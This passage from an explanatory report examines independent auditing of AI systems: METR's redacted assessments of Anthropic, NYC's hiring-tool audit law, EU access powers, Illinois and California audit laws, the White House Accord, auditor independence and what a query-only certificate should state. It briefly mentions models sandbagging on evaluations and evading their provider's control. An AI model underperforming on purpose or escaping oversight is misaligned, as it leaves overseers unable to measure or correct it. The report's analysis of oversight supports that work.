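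METR had much more access for its next assessment, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate of a factor just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with this figure, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3.

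METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The report also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

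OpenAI's terms create a similar problem, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes the conversations that Chiodo thinks auditors need most the hardest to use in a public report. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they won't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

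Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that secrecy is especially harmful in this field because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. A financial auditor can keep a client's records private and still give a useful opinion because readers know which accounting rules the auditor applied. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules yet, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop them if the judgements and the evidence behind them stay hidden.

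## What laws and agreements ask of auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access under agreements whose terms the companies set. A law can require a provider to accept an audit or hand over information. The laws passed so far differ widely in what auditors must show, and few allow them to prove it with queries alone.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly, and tell candidates about the tool.

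For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate each group's disparate impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

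The required audit compares the shares of men and women who score above the median, so it can miss a large gap at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and half of each group is above the median. The audit's ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and those are 40 men and 10 women, then 2% of the women and 8% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

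The audit also doesn't cover age, disability, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well. An auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no pass mark, not even the four-fifths rule. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

All of this requires only the tool's decisions and each person's group, not access to the model's internals. But the decisions should come from real use, and employers and providers hold those records. Test data is acceptable only when there isn't enough real data, and the published summary must explain why test data was used. An outsider who ran a careful paired test of the same tool would therefore learn something the official audit misses, but the test wouldn't satisfy the law.

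Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly: the tool's output must be the only criterion, outweigh every other criterion, or overrule a person's conclusion. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, and outsiders cannot tell which.

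The city has had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one. The law relies on public posting, and the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted.

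*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the civil society group Center for Democracy and Technology, treats New York City's experience as a warning. It says the city's law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, and that badly designed audit rules could protect AI companies more than people. A rule that accepts a ratio calculated from a favourable threshold, and attaches no consequence to the result, would fit that description. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

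### Powers to demand access in the European Union

The EU's two main laws in this area give more power to regulators than to private auditors. One of them, the Digital Services Act, has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules are for online services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of these services must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks it creates. It must answer the auditor's questions and provide all relevant data and access to its premises. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain why if it couldn't examine something.

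Queries can supply some of this evidence. For example, an auditor could use test accounts to check whether a recommendation system shows harmful posts to teenagers. To judge whether the company assessed that risk properly, the auditor also needs access to its internal documents and staff.

Regulators can require a designated service to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them, and the Commission can order access to its databases and algorithms. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to the public. Detailed rules for those requests took effect in October 2025.

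The AI Act, passed in 2024, treats general-purpose models separately from "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". These enforcement powers apply from August 2, 2026, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

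The law therefore doesn't limit the AI Office to one level of access. The Office could start with queries and ask for more access if the results were inconclusive. Queries might be enough to evaluate whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but the Office would have good reason to ask for permission to retrain the model if it were looking for sandbagging.

For high-risk systems, the Act gives national authorities full access to the provider's documents and to its training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have either exhausted the tests and checks based on the other material or found them insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for a technical test of a system if its documents don't show whether it discriminates.

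The provider of a hiring tool, not an outsider, checks it against the EU AI Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools.

### State laws on the most capable models

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and providers of these models must be audited if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The law would not cover a highly capable model trained with less computing power.

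These providers must publish a framework that explains how they manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers, for example, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its provider's control. From January 1, 2028, each provider must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on the framework.

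The auditor has to show that a company did what the law and its own framework require. Suppose a framework commits a company to testing every new model for help with biological weapons and not releasing any that score above a set limit. The auditor would check that the tests took place, that the score was below the limit, and that someone with authority reviewed it. If the auditor queried the released model and got dangerous answers, that would be a reason to examine the tests more closely. But even a thousand refusals wouldn't show that the company ran any tests, or that it protects the weights of its unreleased models.

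The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the provider publishes under the Act. The provider may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit provision doesn't mention querying models, retraining them or seeing their weights, so auditors and providers will have to settle whether "materials" includes the model.

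The provider must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The provider must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

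California and New York have similar laws on catastrophic risk, but these don't require an audit. Providers only have to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins. In September 2026, California also passed two laws about the auditors themselves.

One California law creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A university team that queries a chatbot on its own initiative and publishes the results isn't doing that, so it shouldn't need to register, but it also couldn't present its findings as a covered audit.

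The other law concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state will recognise as expert in assessing AI risks. A state agency must set the criteria by January 1, 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law explicitly does not require companies to hire these auditors, but companies might still want the certificate for use in court. An early version of the bill would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or damage, and a later one would have made courts presume that a certified provider had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, which greatly reduces the risk that a company could buy legal protection with a weak audit.

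Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports.

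The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It also had no dates until December 3, when the White House published these, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
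- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start work up to a month before the standards exist. Each company sets its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets them even if they require very little.

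An auditor can't fulfil the Accord with queries if the company takes the text seriously, because querying a released model can't show whether monitoring worked during training. But the Accord doesn't specify a method or a level of access. A company that hired a firm to send 1,000 prompts to its chatbot would have an external evaluator by the deadline, as would a company that gave six people access to its internal systems.

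Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter requirements for assessors. But she is right about the text, and her criticism holds even for readers who reject her preferred solution, which includes accreditation.

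### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most of these regimes, the organisation under audit picks the auditor and pays the bill.

| Regime | Who chooses and pays | Rule on independence |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer or the tool's provider | No part in making, selling or using the tool, and no financial interest in either company |
| EU Digital Services Act, yearly audit | The online service | No related consulting for a year before or after, no fee that depends on the result, and no more than ten years in a row |
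| EU AI Act, evaluation of a general-purpose model | The European Commission | Experts must be independent |
| Illinois | The provider | No financial interest in each other, and no fee that depends on the result |
| White House Accord | The company | "Independent", with no definition |

A ban on fees that depend on the result removes only the most direct pressure on auditors. An auditor that a provider rehires every year still has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the Illinois audit provision doesn't limit how many years a firm can serve the same provider. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience or the required independence. A shortage could help auditors resist pressure, since a provider would struggle to replace them, but it could also lead the state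 to tolerate weak auditors.

California's register has more detailed rules. An auditor may not assess controls that it helped to design, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while the audit lasts. An earlier version of the bill would have also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor could go easy on a company in the hope of being hired there soon after the audit.

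The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for these laws, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputation on every company's books. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example is also evidence against relying on reputation, because the risk to Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving those accounts. Accountants also have agreed rules to apply, which AI auditors lack. The California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature" at a committee hearing reported by Citizen Portal, warning that registering auditors without objective standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust".

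The Chamber represents businesses that would have to undergo audits, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has no such interest, agrees about the state of the science. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise, but that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want them to. The Chamber wanted to wait for standards, whereas the Center lists conditions that would make outside assessment effective.

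OpenAI has endorsed the framework shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that already follows one of these laws can meet most of the requirements of the other two at little extra cost. The main exception is the Illinois audit, which a provider can avoid by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has recognised as equivalent. That law or document would have to require independent audits at least as strict, which the Accord currently does not.

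### Testing without the provider's permission

The Illinois Act gives access rights to the auditor that the provider hires, and California's two laws give no right to test a company's systems without its consent. An outside researcher therefore still depends on the provider's terms of service. If these prohibit automated queries or fake accounts, the provider can close the accounts of a researcher who uses them, or sue the researcher for breach of contract.

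Auditors in the US face less risk of criminal charges than they once did. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. A federal district court in Washington, DC ruled that breaking a site's terms would not by itself violate the main federal anti-hacking law. The ruling doesn't bind other courts or stop a provider from blocking such a test.

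EU law limits how far the largest online services can use their terms of service to block researchers. The Digital Services Act requires these services to let eligible researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing this access. X's terms had banned researchers from collecting public data automatically. The right of access covers posts and similar material, but it doesn't entitle researchers to send a chatbot thousands of test questions.

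### What a certificate based on queries should state

A query-only audit can still be useful to a hospital buying a chatbot or a court that wants an error rate, provided readers know what the auditor did. The California register law will require a covered audit's report to state its scope, results and limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. Diakopoulos would also have auditors disclose the thresholds they used and any problems with the sample. Desai wants reports to name the safeguards that the assessor examined and those it excluded.

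These lists are general, and a verdict based on querying a system needs more specific entries. In the hypothetical example below, a hospital has hired an auditor to test a chatbot for dangerous medical advice.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The provider's March 1, 2027 version, through the API, with the hospital's own instructions |
| Access | Queries only, from the hospital's ordinary account; the provider had no notice of the audit |
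| Dates | March 8–12, 2027 |
| Query budget | 3,000 requests, one answer each |
| Source of the queries | A random sample of questions that the hospital's staff asked in February |
| Scoring | A judge model, which missed about 10% of dangerous answers in a check by doctors |
| Result | No answers flagged; failure rate below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence |
| Not tested | Longer conversations, deliberate attacks, rare triggers, later versions |

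The limit of 0.11% is 3/m, the earlier rule for audits without failures, divided by 0.9 because the judge catches 90% of failures. The meaning of this limit also depends on each of the other entries. If the auditor had written the questions instead of sampling them, the limit would be weak evidence of the hospital's own failure rate. If the provider had known which account to watch, it could have altered the answers. If the auditor had run 20 sets of tests and reported only the best, the confidence level would be wrong, so the certificate should also list every test that the auditor ran.

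"No answers flagged as dangerous in 3,000 typical staff questions, March 2027" is a more accurate summary of this audit than "Certified safe."

The certificate also needs an end date, because providers change their systems. Desai describes a new joint offering from AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents every three months, which is more frequent than New York City's yearly audit. But some of the commercial endpoints in the monitoring study described earlier changed within weeks, so a quarterly certificate could describe a system that customers stopped using two months earlier. An auditor can reduce this problem by limiting the certificate to a named version and repeating a small set of queries between full tests.
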